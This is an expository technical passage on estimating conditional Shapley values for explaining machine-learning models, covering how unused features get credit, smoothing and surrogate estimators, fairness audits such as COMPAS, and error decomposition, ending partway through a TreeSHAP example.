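Training a second model to estimate the averages may not avoid the problem. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposed a network that receives only the known features and learns to predict the original model's output. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) proved that the network with the lowest possible error on the training sample reproduces the matching averages exactly. If an income occurs only once, the best prediction for it is the model's output for the one person who has it. A network flexible enough to memorise the sample therefore also gives equal credit, although Yeh and colleagues note that strong regularisation may prevent this.

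### An unused feature with half the credit

Sundararajan and Najmi use a table of three possible inputs to show how this can affect an unused feature. The model, $f=y^2$, ignores $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a very small probability.

| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | $f=y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The explained input is the rare pair (5,5). Its output exceeds the average of about 2.5 by 22.5, and attribution divides this difference between the two features. Learning either $x=5$ or $y=5$ is enough to identify the pair, so conditional attribution gives the full 22.5 to whichever feature comes first. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25. Interventional attribution gives 22.5 to $y$ and nothing to $x$.

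The odd result occurs only for the rare pair. For the input (1,2), learning that $x=1$ hardly changes the average output, so $x$ gets almost no credit and $y$ gets about 1.5. An analyst who tried the method on a few typical inputs would not notice the problem.

Linearity fails on the same table when we introduce a second model, $f=x$, and explain each model using only the feature that appears in it. Then $y$ gets 22.5 for the first model and $x$ gets 4 for the second. The sum of the two models, $y^2+x$, outputs 30 for the rare pair and 3.5 on average, and each feature gets 13.25. The credits for the separate models don't add up to the credits for their sum because the list of features has changed. If we count both features every time, each gets 11.25 for the first model and 2 for the second, which adds up to 13.25. The problem can arise in ensembles of decision trees, which average the predictions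 of trees that may use different features. Sundararajan and Najmi report large failures of linearity for an ensemble of only two small trees.

Conditional credit also need not preserve monotonicity. In one example, the model is $f=100x+y$, and the inputs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally likely. Raising $y$ always raises the output, but when $x=1$, changing $y$ from 0 to 1 lowers its conditional credit from about 16.1 to −7.9. In these data $y=0$ occurs only when $x=1$, so learning that $y=0$ reveals that $x=1$, and $x$ affects the output far more than $y$ does. A reader could easily conclude from the attributions that a higher $y$ lowers the output.

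### A linear model of diabetes

Sundararajan and Najmi also applied the matching procedure to real data on 442 diabetes patients. The ten features were age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements, and the outcome was a measure of disease progression a year later. They trained a linear model on three quarters of the patients with lasso regression, which can set coefficients to exactly zero. Only three features had nonzero coefficients: body mass index (399), one of the blood measurements (291) and blood pressure (4.9). The model explained 35% of the variance.

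When explaining predictions for 20 patients, the matching procedure gave credit to the seven features the model did not use, whereas baseline attribution gave them zero. Credit still differed between features. For example, it varied more from patient to patient for body mass index than for sex, which suggests that enough values were repeated in the data for the procedure to reflect some of the model's behavior.

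Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gives all ten features identical credit. They don't plot this result, but it follows from the formula for equal credit, because the noise makes every value unique. If a patient's predicted score were 50 points above average, each feature would get 5 points, including the seven with a coefficient of zero. The noise would hardly change the patient's prediction or the interventional attributions for this linear model.

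### Too few rows, or the wrong question

A conditional attribution can credit a feature the model does not use for two reasons. The estimate of the average output may be wrong because too few rows match, an error that more data can correct. Even when the estimate is right, the feature can get credit because it carries information about features the model does use, and more data will not remove that credit.

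Both can produce the same number, as an example in *Variable importance without impossible data* by Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) shows. The example has three yes-or-no features and the model $f=x_1-2x_2$, which ignores $x_3$. The explained input is (0,0,0). If all eight combinations are equally common, $x_3$ gets zero credit. If (1,1,0) is impossible and the other seven are equally common, $x_3$ gets 2/63, or about 0.03. That credit comes entirely from the one third of orders in which $x_3$ is revealed first. In those orders, learning that $x_3=0$ raises the average output from −3/7 to −1/3, a change of 2/21.

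In the example, (1,1,0) is impossible by assumption, so 2/63 is the correct conditional answer. But suppose (1,1,0) is as common as the other combinations, and a sample of seven people happens to contain one person with each of the others. The calculation still gives 2/63, but this is now an error that a larger sample would correct. We can't tell from the seven rows alone whether (1,1,0) is impossible or just missing from the sample.

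Sundararajan and Najmi's $y^2$ table lists the probabilities for the whole population, in which $y=5$ whenever $x=5$. No amount of data would therefore remove the 11.25 credited to $x$, even though Sundararajan and Najmi explain it by the equal-credit result, which makes it look like a problem of small samples. The reversal of $y$'s credit in the monotonicity example would also persist with more data, because it too comes from the population's probabilities.

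The earlier linear model with two correlated features, $f=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, lets us measure how much each cause contributes. If the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the average of $X_2$ among people with a given $x_1$ is exactly $\rho x_1$, and vice versa. The four values we need are therefore

$$v(\emptyset)=\beta_0,\qquad v(\{1\})=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2\rho x_1,$$

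$$v(\{2\})=\beta_0+\beta_2x_2+\beta_1\rho x_2,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=f(x).$$

Rozenfeld's formula is the average of what $x_1$ adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. When $\beta_1=0$, $x_1$ still gets a credit of $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. The derivation uses no sample, so this credit can't be a sampling error.

We can compare the formula with the matching procedure using the model $f=x_2$ and the input (2,2). In a sample with no repeated values and an average output of zero, matching always divides the difference of 2 between the model's output and the average equally, giving 1 to each feature.

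| Correlation | Exact conditional credit for unused $x_1$ | Credit for $x_1$ by matching | Part due to too few matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

When the features are independent, all of the credit is estimation error. At a correlation of 0.9, nearly all of the credit would remain even if we knew the distribution perfectly. Matching always gives the answer that would be correct if the two features were exact copies, because each value in such a sample appears in only one row and so determines the other feature's value.

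For features with a limited number of possible values, more rows eventually provide enough exact matches. For continuous features, an exact match never turns up, so more rows don't help unless the analyst also counts near matches as similar (smoothing) or fits a model of how the features are distributed. Done well, either method can bring the estimate closer to the exact conditional credit as the data grow, but that credit still isn't zero.

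The diabetes results probably have both causes. Some of the seven unused features may well carry information about body mass index or the blood measurement that the model uses, and if so they deserve some conditional credit. Sundararajan and Najmi's test doesn't show how much credit they deserve. The effect of the noise comes purely from estimation, because such small changes barely affect how the real measurements are related.

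Rozenfeld argues that only the conditional method has a lasting flaw. He says the problems with interventional attribution come from sparse data or poor extrapolation by the model, and that these are practical problems that can often be at least partly fixed. That seems too generous to the interventional method. In the earlier example of a model with the extra term $c\,(x_1-x_2)$, where the two features are always equal, no amount of realistic data would determine $c$, yet the interventional attributions depend on it.

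The same conditional effect occurs in global sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs account for the variation in a simulation's output. There the Shapley value divides the output's variance among the inputs, rather than dividing a single prediction. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) gives the exact shares for the model $Y=X_1$ when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are normal with correlation $\rho$. $X_1$ receives $1-\rho^2/2$ of the variance and $X_2$ receives $\rho^2/2$. At a correlation of 0.9, $X_2$ receives about 40% of the variance, although the model doesn't use it. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) refers to this effect as "Shapley's joke".

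### Copies of a feature

If unused features can receive credit, the analyst has to decide which ones to include. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that this choice also changes the credit of the other features. To two features, A and B, they add a third, C, that always equals B. C adds no information, and the model's predictions stay the same.

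With only A and B, each comes first in half of the orders:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,[v(A)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac12\,[v(A,B)-v(B)]$$

With the copy included, A comes first in only a third of the orders. In the other two thirds, B or C comes before it, and either one gives all the information that the pair contains:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\,[v(A)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac23\,[v(A,B)-v(B)]$$

The two formulas agree if A adds the same amount whether or not B is known, as in an additive model with independent features. Otherwise, A's credit changes, and so does the combined credit of B and its copy.

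To see how this could affect an audit, let A be income, B a protected attribute such as race, and C a neighborhood code that matches B perfectly. Suppose the average score is 0.80, and an applicant's expected score is 0.60 if we know only her income, 0.60 if we know only her protected attribute, and 0.50 if we know both.

| Features included | Income | Protected attribute | Neighborhood code |
|---|---|---|---|
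| Income and protected attribute | −0.150 | −0.150 | not included |
| All three | −0.133 | −0.083 | −0.083 |

An auditor finds that the protected attribute matters as much as income if they leave out the neighborhood code, but much less if they include it, even though the bank's decisions are the same. If nine columns, including the protected attribute, all carried the same information, each would get a credit of only about −0.02.

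Under conditional attribution, adding a column that the model doesn't use can change the other features' credits. More data can't fix this, because the calculation already assumes that the distribution is known. Interventional attribution avoids the problem, since the other credits stay the same. Conditional attribution could treat exact copies as a single feature, but features are more often partial copies, and Kumar and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious when two related features should count as separate players. Revealing causes before their effects would also work if the analyst knew which features cause which, but Kumar and colleagues regard the need for this prior causal knowledge as a significant limitation.

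### When an unused feature should get credit

The usual defense of crediting an unused feature, which Chen and colleagues made for bank models, is that the credit can reveal indirect reliance on a sensitive feature. In redlining, for example, a lender discriminates by race without using it as an input, by refusing people from certain neighborhoods. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* quotes a description of conditional credit as reflecting the model's dependence on the information a feature carries, "rather than its algebraic dependence".

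 That 2025 paper takes the phrase from Jethani and colleagues, and mainly uses the conditional version itself.

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Race was not one of its inputs. The model is proprietary, so nobody outside the company could run it on new inputs, but matching needs only the scores it had already given to real people. The data cover 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. Race's credit for a high-risk prediction was positive for every Black defendant, averaging 0.067, and negative for every White defendant, averaging −0.101.

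A shortage of matches is unlikely to explain these numbers. Mase and colleagues grouped age into three ranges and prior arrests into five, and the other three features (race, gender and whether the charge was a felony) have two values each. That makes 120 possible combinations, with an average of about 44 defendants in each.

The numbers are less clear as evidence about fairness. They show that race carries information about the scores, but this would also be true if the tool used only age and criminal history and these differed between the groups. Mase and colleagues cite a study by Rudin and colleagues that found no evidence that the scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. They therefore also explained the difference between what each defendant did and what the tool predicted. Race's average credit for this difference was −0.036 for Black defendants and 0.054 for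 White defendants, so being Black was associated with reoffending less than predicted, and being White with reoffending more. This is more relevant to fairness than the credit for the prediction alone, but Mase and colleagues warn that the data are probably inadequate for judging COMPAS itself.

An auditor also needs software that can produce this kind of credit. TreeSHAP, a fast method for models made of decision trees, estimates conditional averages from the trees themselves. Kumar and colleagues explain that the trees contain no information about features they don't use, so TreeSHAP gives those features zero credit.

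The reply is much weaker when the protected attribute is an input. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a moving company that uses a model to hire every man and no women. Of the applicants, 10% are women, none of whom lift well, 40% are men who don't lift well, and 50% are men who do. For a man who lifts well, conditional attribution gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting. Because the model ignores lifting, this hides half of its reliance on sex. Interventional attribution gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting.

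Their second model hires only men who lift well. None of the women in the data lift well, so on these applicants the model makes the same decisions as one that hires anyone who lifts well. Conditional attribution therefore gives both models the same scores, which for a man who lifts well are 0.028 for sex and 0.472 for lifting. But if a woman who lifted well applied, the men-only model would reject her and the other would hire her. Interventional attribution does distinguish the models, giving sex 0.05 under the men-only model and zero under the other, but only because it evaluates them on women who lift well, who don't appear in the data.

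Credit for an unused feature also doesn't help someone who wants to change a decision. Mase and colleagues point out that telling a loan applicant to change a feature the model ignores would be bad advice. The case for such credit is therefore strongest when the auditor wants to know whether the outputs vary with a protected attribute that isn't an input, has enough matching rows to measure this, and hasn't included other features that duplicate the attribute.

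Even then, we can't tell from the number whether the model uses the feature directly. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) suggests also computing a second measure, which divides the variance so that unused inputs get zero. An input that scores above zero on the Shapley measure but zero on the second matters only through its correlation with inputs that the model uses. Researchers still disagree about whether a measure of importance should give such inputs any credit. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls crediting them undesirable and proposes another way to divide the variance.

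## Smoothing and regularising the conditional estimate

When too few training examples match the explained input exactly, the simplest remedy is to include near matches. To explain the score of someone who earns $41,250, an analyst can average the bank's scores over everyone who earns between $40,000 and $42,500. The smoothing width is how far a training example can be from the explained input and still count as similar.

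Sundararajan and Najmi applied smoothing to their linear model of diabetes. They counted a patient as a match on a feature if the patient's value lay within 0.1 standard deviations of the value for the patient being explained, then repeated the calculation with 0.2. Smoothing made the attributions less sensitive to noise, but the results depended on the width. The attribution to one blood measurement changed noticeably between the two widths, even though the model doesn't use it. They concluded that it is "still unclear how much smoothing to do".

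Both widths are also so narrow that few patients would match on several features. If the features were independent and normally distributed, and a patient was exactly average on all of them, about 26 of the roughly 330 training patients would lie within 0.1 standard deviations of that patient on any one feature, about two on two features, and probably none on three. With a width of 0.2, the numbers are about 52, eight and one. Correlation between the features would raise these counts, but a patient with unusual values would have fewer neighbors.

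Another drawback of their version is that it averages the model's outputs for the neighbors themselves. Even when every feature is known, the average can include other patients, so it may differ from the model's output for the explained input. If it does, the attributions add up to the wrong total. With an infinite width, every set of known features gives the same overall average, so all the attributions are zero.

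### Weighting rows by distance

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, avoid this by keeping the known features at the explained input's values and taking only the unknown ones from the training rows. They also replace the sharp cut-off with weights that fall smoothly with distance. If $x^i$ is the $i$-th training row, their estimate is

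$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f(x_S,\,x^i_{\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the smoothing width and $D_i$ is the distance between the row and the explained input, measured on the known features only:

$$D_i^2=\frac{(x_S-x^i_S)^{\top}\,\Sigma_S^{-1}\,(x_S-x^i_S)}{|S|}$$

Here $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the known features. With a single known feature, $D_i$ is the gap in standard deviations. At $\sigma=0.1$, a row 0.1 standard deviations away gets a weight of 0.61, and one 0.3 away gets 0.01. With several known features, the covariance matrix makes unusual combinations count as more distant. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, a row one standard deviation higher on both is at a distance of 0.73, but a row one standard deviation higher on the first and one lower on the second is at 3.2. Dividing by $|S|$ keeps distances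 comparable as more features become known. To save computation, the sum can stop once the heaviest rows account for, for example, 90% of the total weight.

The smoothing width $\sigma$ controls how close the estimate is to exact matching or to interventional attribution. If $\sigma$ is infinite, every row has a weight of 1 and the formula becomes the interventional one. If $\sigma$ shrinks to zero and the explained input is one of the training rows, only exact matches count, so all features get equal credit when each of the input's values is unique in the training data.

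### The same width on two datasets

This example uses the model $f=x_1$ and two training sets of five rows each. For simplicity, rows within the width get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0.

- Data A: (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4). The explained input is (4,4).
- Data B: (0,3), (1,0), (2,4), (3,1), (4,2). The explained input is (4,2).

In both cases the model outputs 4 and its average output is 2, leaving a difference of 2 to divide between the features. Whenever $x_1$ is known, $v=4$. The width matters only when $x_2$ alone is known, because $x_1$ then has to come from the matching rows.

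With a width of one, the matches for $x_2=4$ in Data A are (3,3) and (4,4), so $v$ is the average of 3 and 4, or 3.5. Revealing $x_2$ first adds 1.5 and revealing it second adds nothing, so its attribution is their average, 0.75. In Data B, the matches for $x_2=2$ are (0,3), (3,1) and (4,2), so $v$ is 2.33 and the attribution of $x_2$ is 0.17.

| Smoothing width | Data A: $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Data B: $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
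|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| One | 1.25 and 0.75 | 1.83 and 0.17 |
| Infinite | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

Suppose that Data A comes from a population in which the two features are always equal, and Data B from one in which they are independent, with the values 0 to 4 equally common in both. The exact conditional attributions are 1 and 1 for A, and 2 and 0 for B. Widening the match removes a real dependence in A and one that arose by chance in the sample in B, so no single width is right for both. At a width of zero or infinity, the two datasets give identical attributions.

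Smoothing with the known values held fixed also reintroduces off-distribution inputs. In Data A the features are always equal, but a width of one requires running the model on (3,4). This is harmless for $f=x_1$, but not for the earlier model $h=x_1+10\,(x_1-x_2)$, which makes the same predictions on all real data. The attributions for $h$ are 1 and 1 at a width of zero, 6.25 and −4.25 at a width of one, and 22 and −20 at an infinite width. Even a modest width makes the result depend heavily on how the model behaves where there are no data.

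### Choosing the width from the data

A small width bases the estimate on a few rows, so it varies a lot from sample to sample. A large width makes the estimate more stable but includes rows that are too different. Aas and colleagues note that strongly dependent features need a small width, while a larger width is better for independent features because distant rows do no harm.

To choose between widths, they treat the estimate as a regression problem. For each training row, they compute $f(x_S,x^i_{\bar S})$ and predict it from the row's own values of the known features, by averaging over nearby rows. They then pick the width that minimises the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), a standard measure that rewards accurate predictions and penalises flexibility. With $m$ training rows, it is

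$$\text{AICc}=\log\hat\tau^2+\frac{1+\mathrm{tr}(H)/m}{1-(\mathrm{tr}(H)+2)/m}$$

(The paper prints the last $m$ as a 2, apparently by mistake.) The first term is the logarithm of the mean squared prediction error. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of each row's weight in its own prediction. It equals 1 at an infinite width, where every row has a weight of $1/m$, and rises to $m$ when each prediction depends only on its own row. A very small width makes the prediction error tiny, but the penalty grows without limit as $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ approaches $m-2$.

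We can try this on the two small datasets, again with the sharp cut-off. For Data B, AICc is lowest at an infinite width, which gives the correct attributions of 2 and 0. For Data A, it is lowest at a width of two, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. The criterion detects that the features in A are related, but with only five rows, the width it selects still smooths away half of the credit that $x_2$ should get.

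This partly answers the complaint that nothing determines the width, but it takes a lot of computation because the best width can differ for every set of known features and every explained input. Aas and colleagues therefore also tried using one width for all sets of the same size, which takes less computation, and a fixed width of 0.1 in all cases.

They compared the full AICc, its faster version and the fixed width on simulated data with three features, where they could calculate the exact conditional Shapley values. They generated ten training sets of 2,000 rows and explained 100 predictions for each. The faster version of AICc did about as well as the full one. AICc was more accurate than the fixed width for a linear model with normally distributed features, but the fixed width was more accurate throughout when the features had skewed distributions with many extreme values.

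Every version of the kernel method was more accurate than interventional attribution once the normally distributed features had a correlation above 0.05. But accuracy here meant closeness to the exact conditional value, so interventional attribution was bound to do badly with dependent features. Janzing and colleagues did the reverse in their tests, using the interventional value as the truth.

Near matches become scarce as the number of known features grows. In a simulation by Aas and colleagues with ten features, the average error was 1.18 for interventional attribution and 0.31 for the kernel method with a width of 0.1. The error fell to 0.20 when they used the kernel method only for sets of up to three known features and a fitted normal distribution for larger sets.

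### Training a surrogate on partial inputs

The network that *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposed for predicting a model's output from the known features, called a surrogate, has no explicit width. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a row $x$ from the training data and run the original model on it to get $f(x)$.
2. Choose a random set $S$ of features to reveal, with the probabilities used in the Shapley formula.
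3. Replace the other features with −1, a value that never occurs in the data.
4. Adjust the surrogate $g$ to reduce the squared error $\bigl(f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr)^2$.

The mean of a group of cases is the single prediction that minimises squared error. With unlimited data, the best $g(x_S)$ is therefore the average output among inputs that share the known values, which is the conditional value function. The surrogate is one network that handles every set of features, so it can apply what it learns from common combinations to rare ones. This method never evaluates the original model on spliced inputs, but each new model needs its own surrogate.

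The paper tested this on a survey of drug use, with a random forest that used ten yes-or-no features, including the use of other drugs, to predict whether a person had taken LSD. With so few possible answers, matching works well and gives a benchmark. The mean squared error on test data was 0.0436 for matching, 0.0441 for the surrogate and 0.0634 for the interventional average. The error can't reach zero because partial inputs don't fully determine the model's output. The surrogate came very close to the best possible result, but there was little need for it on this data. On three datasets without such a benchmark, its error was between 27% and 73% lower than that of the interventional average.

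This success depends on not fitting the surrogate too closely to its training data, because Yeh and colleagues showed that a surrogate with the lowest possible training error reproduces exact matching. On a finite training set, the best prediction for any combination of known values is the mean output of the rows that share them.

The network can improve on matching only through regularisation, meaning anything that keeps it from fitting its training data perfectly, such as limited size or limited training. Regularisation has the same role as the smoothing width, but nobody can directly read off how much smoothing it applies. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* sets it by trying three network sizes and two learning rates and keeping the combination with the lowest error on held-out rows. This guards against memorising, because memorised answers don't help on new rows. The procedure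 selected the largest size on all four datasets.

Yeh and colleagues go further and claim that a sufficiently flexible surrogate converges to the matching estimate rather than the true conditional value. Their proof concerns the optimum on a fixed training set, so a network tuned on held-out rows may not reach it. Memorising does happen in practice, though. A surrogate they trained on census data for another experiment had a squared error of 0.0136 on the training rows and 0.0278 on held-out rows.

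They also tested an extreme case, with the model $f=10x_1-10x_2$ and three independent features, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The explained input is (3, −3, 10), for which the model outputs 60. The third feature, which the model ignores, has a value far outside the rest of the data. Since the features are independent, the correct attributions are 30, 30 and 0, but exact matching gives 20 to each feature.

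A little smoothing can make this worse. The values 3 and −3 are unusual but have some neighbors, so revealing either alone gives an estimate near the correct 30. The value 10 has no neighbors except the explained input, so revealing it gives an estimate near 60. If the estimate is also 60 for every set of two or more known features, the unused feature gets an attribution of 30 and the other two get 15 each.

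Yeh and colleagues measured the ratio of the third feature's attribution to the average of the other two, a ratio that should be zero. It was 1 for matching. For a surrogate, it was above 1 both with about 1,000 training rows and with 100,000. An estimate that drew samples from a smoothed version of the data distribution also had a ratio above 1 at 1,000 rows, but the ratio fell to nearly zero beyond 10,000. Interventional attribution gave the third feature little credit even with ten rows.

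The surrogate in this test was a weighted average over nearest neighbors rather than a neural network, so it could not learn from the rest of the data that the third feature is irrelevant. A value ten standard deviations from the mean would also practically never occur in normally distributed data. The test shows that local averaging fails where there is no nearby data, but it doesn't measure how well a regularised network would perform there.

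### Separating the two kinds of error

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, describe the choice between too little and too much smoothing in general terms. Let $v$ be the exact conditional value function, $\hat v_m$ an estimate from $m$ rows, and $\hat v_\infty$ the result the same method would give with unlimited rows. Then

$$\phi(\hat v_m)-\phi(v)=\bigl[\phi(\hat v_m)-\phi(\hat v_\infty)\bigr]+\bigl[\phi(\hat v_\infty)-\phi(v)\bigr]$$

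The first bracket is the "observation bias", which comes from having too little data. The second is the "structural bias", which comes from the method's assumptions and remains however many rows there are. Zhao and colleagues call an attribution over-informative if its observation bias is large, because it can then credit irrelevant features. They call it under-informative if its structural bias is large, because it can then miss information that features share. The equation holds for any method, since it only adds and subtracts the same term. It helps identify where a method's errors come from.

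Using the populations assumed earlier for Data A and Data B, we can work out both parts of the error in the credit for $x_2$.

| Smoothing width | A: observation | A: structural | B: observation | B: structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 0 | −0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Infinite | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

As the width grows, the observation bias in B shrinks and the structural bias in A grows. An analyst with only the five rows sees the total attribution but can't tell how much of it comes from each bias.

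Zhao and colleagues apply the same division to other methods. A surrogate has observation bias if it overfits and structural bias if it is too simple or badly trained. TreeSHAP, the fast method for decision trees, has structural bias because it smooths according to the tree's own splits. If a tree splits only at $x_1=10$, TreeSHAP estimates the average output for $x_1=8$ from every case with $x_1$ below 10. They say exact matching has no structural bias because it converges to the right answer as the data grow. This holds for features with a limited number of values, as in the table, but with continuous features new rows never supply exact matches. The error then persists however much data there is, which makes it structural by their definition.

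These terms also assume that the conditional value is the right target. Under this definition, interventional attribution has structural bias whenever ignoring dependence between features changes the result, even if the analyst wants to know how the model responds to each input separately.

They split the structural bias of methods that fill in values from an assumed distribution into two further parts. One comes from running the model on off-distribution inputs, and the other from giving realistic inputs the wrong probabilities. The exact conditional values are unknown for real data, so they measured how often the model receives off-distribution inputs. A short lemma shows that, in the Shapley calculation, the set of known features is equally likely to have any size from zero to one less than the number of features, and that all sets of the same size are equally likely. They generated artificial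 rows in these proportions and trained a classifier to tell them from real rows. They counted an input as off-distribution if its score for being real was below 0.3.

| Source of the unknown values | Bike rentals | Census incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Other rows (interventional) | 54% | 45% |
| One fixed reference input | 67% | 76% |
| Each feature separately, from its own distribution | 76% | 69% |
| Each feature separately, uniform over its range | 87% | 90% |

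The percentages depend on the threshold, and the classifier was trained only on artificial rows of the uniform kind. Still, interventional attribution had the lowest rate on both datasets, and about half of its queries were off-distribution.

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the effects of both biases in explanations of boosted tree models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. In the bike data, all the methods except a surrogate gave temperature much more credit than "feels-like" temperature, although the two have a correlation of 0.99. The census data had one column for hours worked per week and another for the same quantity in minutes. Only the surrogate gave credit to both columns, but in unequal amounts. The correct conditional attributions of two exact copies are equal, so the surrogate had estimated at least some of the averages wrongly. Zhao and colleagues put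 this error down to structural bias, though the test doesn't rule out observation bias.

To measure sensitivity to sparse data, they recomputed the attributions with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rows and compared them with those from the full training set of 15,379 bike records or 32,561 census records. Interventional attributions had stabilised by 1,000 rows. The surrogate needed far more. On the census data, its attributions from 10,000 rows still differed from its full-data attributions much more than those of the other methods did. This comparison probably understates the surrogate's error, because the surrogate trained on all the rows may itself have overfitted.

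Their last experiment suggests that it had, at least for rare inputs. They added a feature of pure noise to each dataset. Its values usually came from a normal distribution centred on 0, but each had a one in a thousand chance of coming from one centred on 10. That gives only about 15 rows with values near 10 in the bike data and 33 in the census data. They trained the surrogate on the full training set, and it still gave the noise a high attribution when the explained input had one of the rare values. Tuning on held-out rows does little to prevent this, because if the surrogate's squared error were ten times as large as usual on one row in a thousand, its average error would rise by less than 1%.

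## Simulation studies of modelling the feature distribution

Near matches run out when the explained input is unusual or the analyst has to match many features at once. An alternative is to fit a model of how all the features are distributed and use it to generate values for the unknown ones. If it generates $K$ sets of values $x^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ that go with the known values $x_S$, the estimate is

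$$v(S)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f\bigl(x_S,\,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

The accuracy of an estimated conditional attribution depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the true one. On real data the true distribution is unknown, so researchers can't check the estimate against the correct value. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the distribution, calculates the exact conditional attributions and measures how far each estimate is from them. Simulations can therefore show which estimator is most accurate under given conditions, but not whether conditional attributions are the right quantity to estimate.

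### Normal distributions and copulas

The simplest assumption is that the features follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that the analyst estimates from the training rows. Given the known features, the unknown ones then also have a normal distribution, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S|S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S|S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

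The first formula starts from the unknown features' averages and shifts them in proportion to how far the known values are from their own averages. The second reduces the spread by the part that the known features explain. Suppose the bank's applicants have an average age of 44 and an average of 10 years in the job, with standard deviations of 12 and 8 and a correlation of 0.6. For a 24-year-old, the formulas give a mean of 2 years in the job and a standard deviation of 6.4. The same estimate of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ works for every set of known features.

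An earlier example shows how modelling the feature distribution helps when data are sparse. The model was $f=x_2$, the features were independent with variance 1, and the explained input was (2,2). Exact matching gave the unused $x_1$ a credit of 1 instead of 0, however many rows there were. With the normal formulas, the credit equals the sample correlation, which is typically about 0.1 away from zero with 100 rows and 0.01 with 10,000. The error is larger for extreme values, though. If $x_1$ were 10 instead of 2, its credit would be five times the sample correlation.

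Assuming a normal distribution can also produce impossible inputs. In the bank example, 38% of the generated 24-year-olds would have spent a negative number of years in their jobs. And a normal distribution captures only straight-line relationships. If $x_2=x_1^2$ and $x_1$ is symmetric around zero, their correlation is zero, so the method treats them as independent even though $x_1$ determines $x_2$.

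Aas and colleagues also proposed a version for features that are far from normal. It uses a Gaussian copula, which separates the shape of each feature's own distribution from the way the features depend on one another:

1. Convert each value to its rank among the training values, and the rank to the corresponding point of a standard normal distribution.
2. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the converted values and use it to generate the unknown features.
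3. Convert the generated values back to the original scale through the ranks.

The generated job tenures now stay within the range of the training data, so none is negative. The dependence between the converted values still has to be linear, and if extreme values tend to occur together, a Gaussian copula understates how often they do. Neither method accepts categories such as occupation unless the analyst first turns them into numbers.

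### Conditional trees and generative networks

Other estimators don't assume a particular shape for the distribution. A conditional inference tree sorts the training rows into groups according to the known features. At each step it splits on the known feature most significantly related to the unknown ones, and it stops when no relation is statistically significant. The analyst then draws the unknown features from the rows in the explained input's group. This resembles near matching, except that the tree determines which rows count as similar, and it also works with categorical features. But when there are few rows, there may be no significant relation to split on, so all the rows stay in one group and the estimate is the same as the interventional one.

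A masked variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to fill in missing features. During training, it receives rows with some features hidden, turns the visible ones into a random code, and learns to generate plausible values for the rest from that code. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposed both this kind of network and the surrogate. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) tested an extension called VAEAC, which also handles categorical features. One network covers all sets of known features, whereas conditional trees require a new tree for every set. The network makes few assumptions about the data, but its accuracy depends on how well the training went.

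### The distribution implied by a decision tree

The tree-path version of TreeSHAP gets its feature distribution from the model it explains. To estimate $v(S)$, the algorithm starts at the top of a decision tree and follows the explained input's branch at each split on a known feature. If a split uses an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

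The result can depend on the order of the splits. Suppose there are 100 training rows with two binary features. Of these, 40 rows are (0,0), 40 are (1,1), and the other two combinations have 10 rows each. The model outputs 1 only when both features are 1, and the explained input is (1,1). A tree can compute this function by splitting first on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$, or first on $x_2$ and then on $x_1$.

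| Method | $v$ if only $x_1$ is known | $v$ if only $x_2$ is known | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
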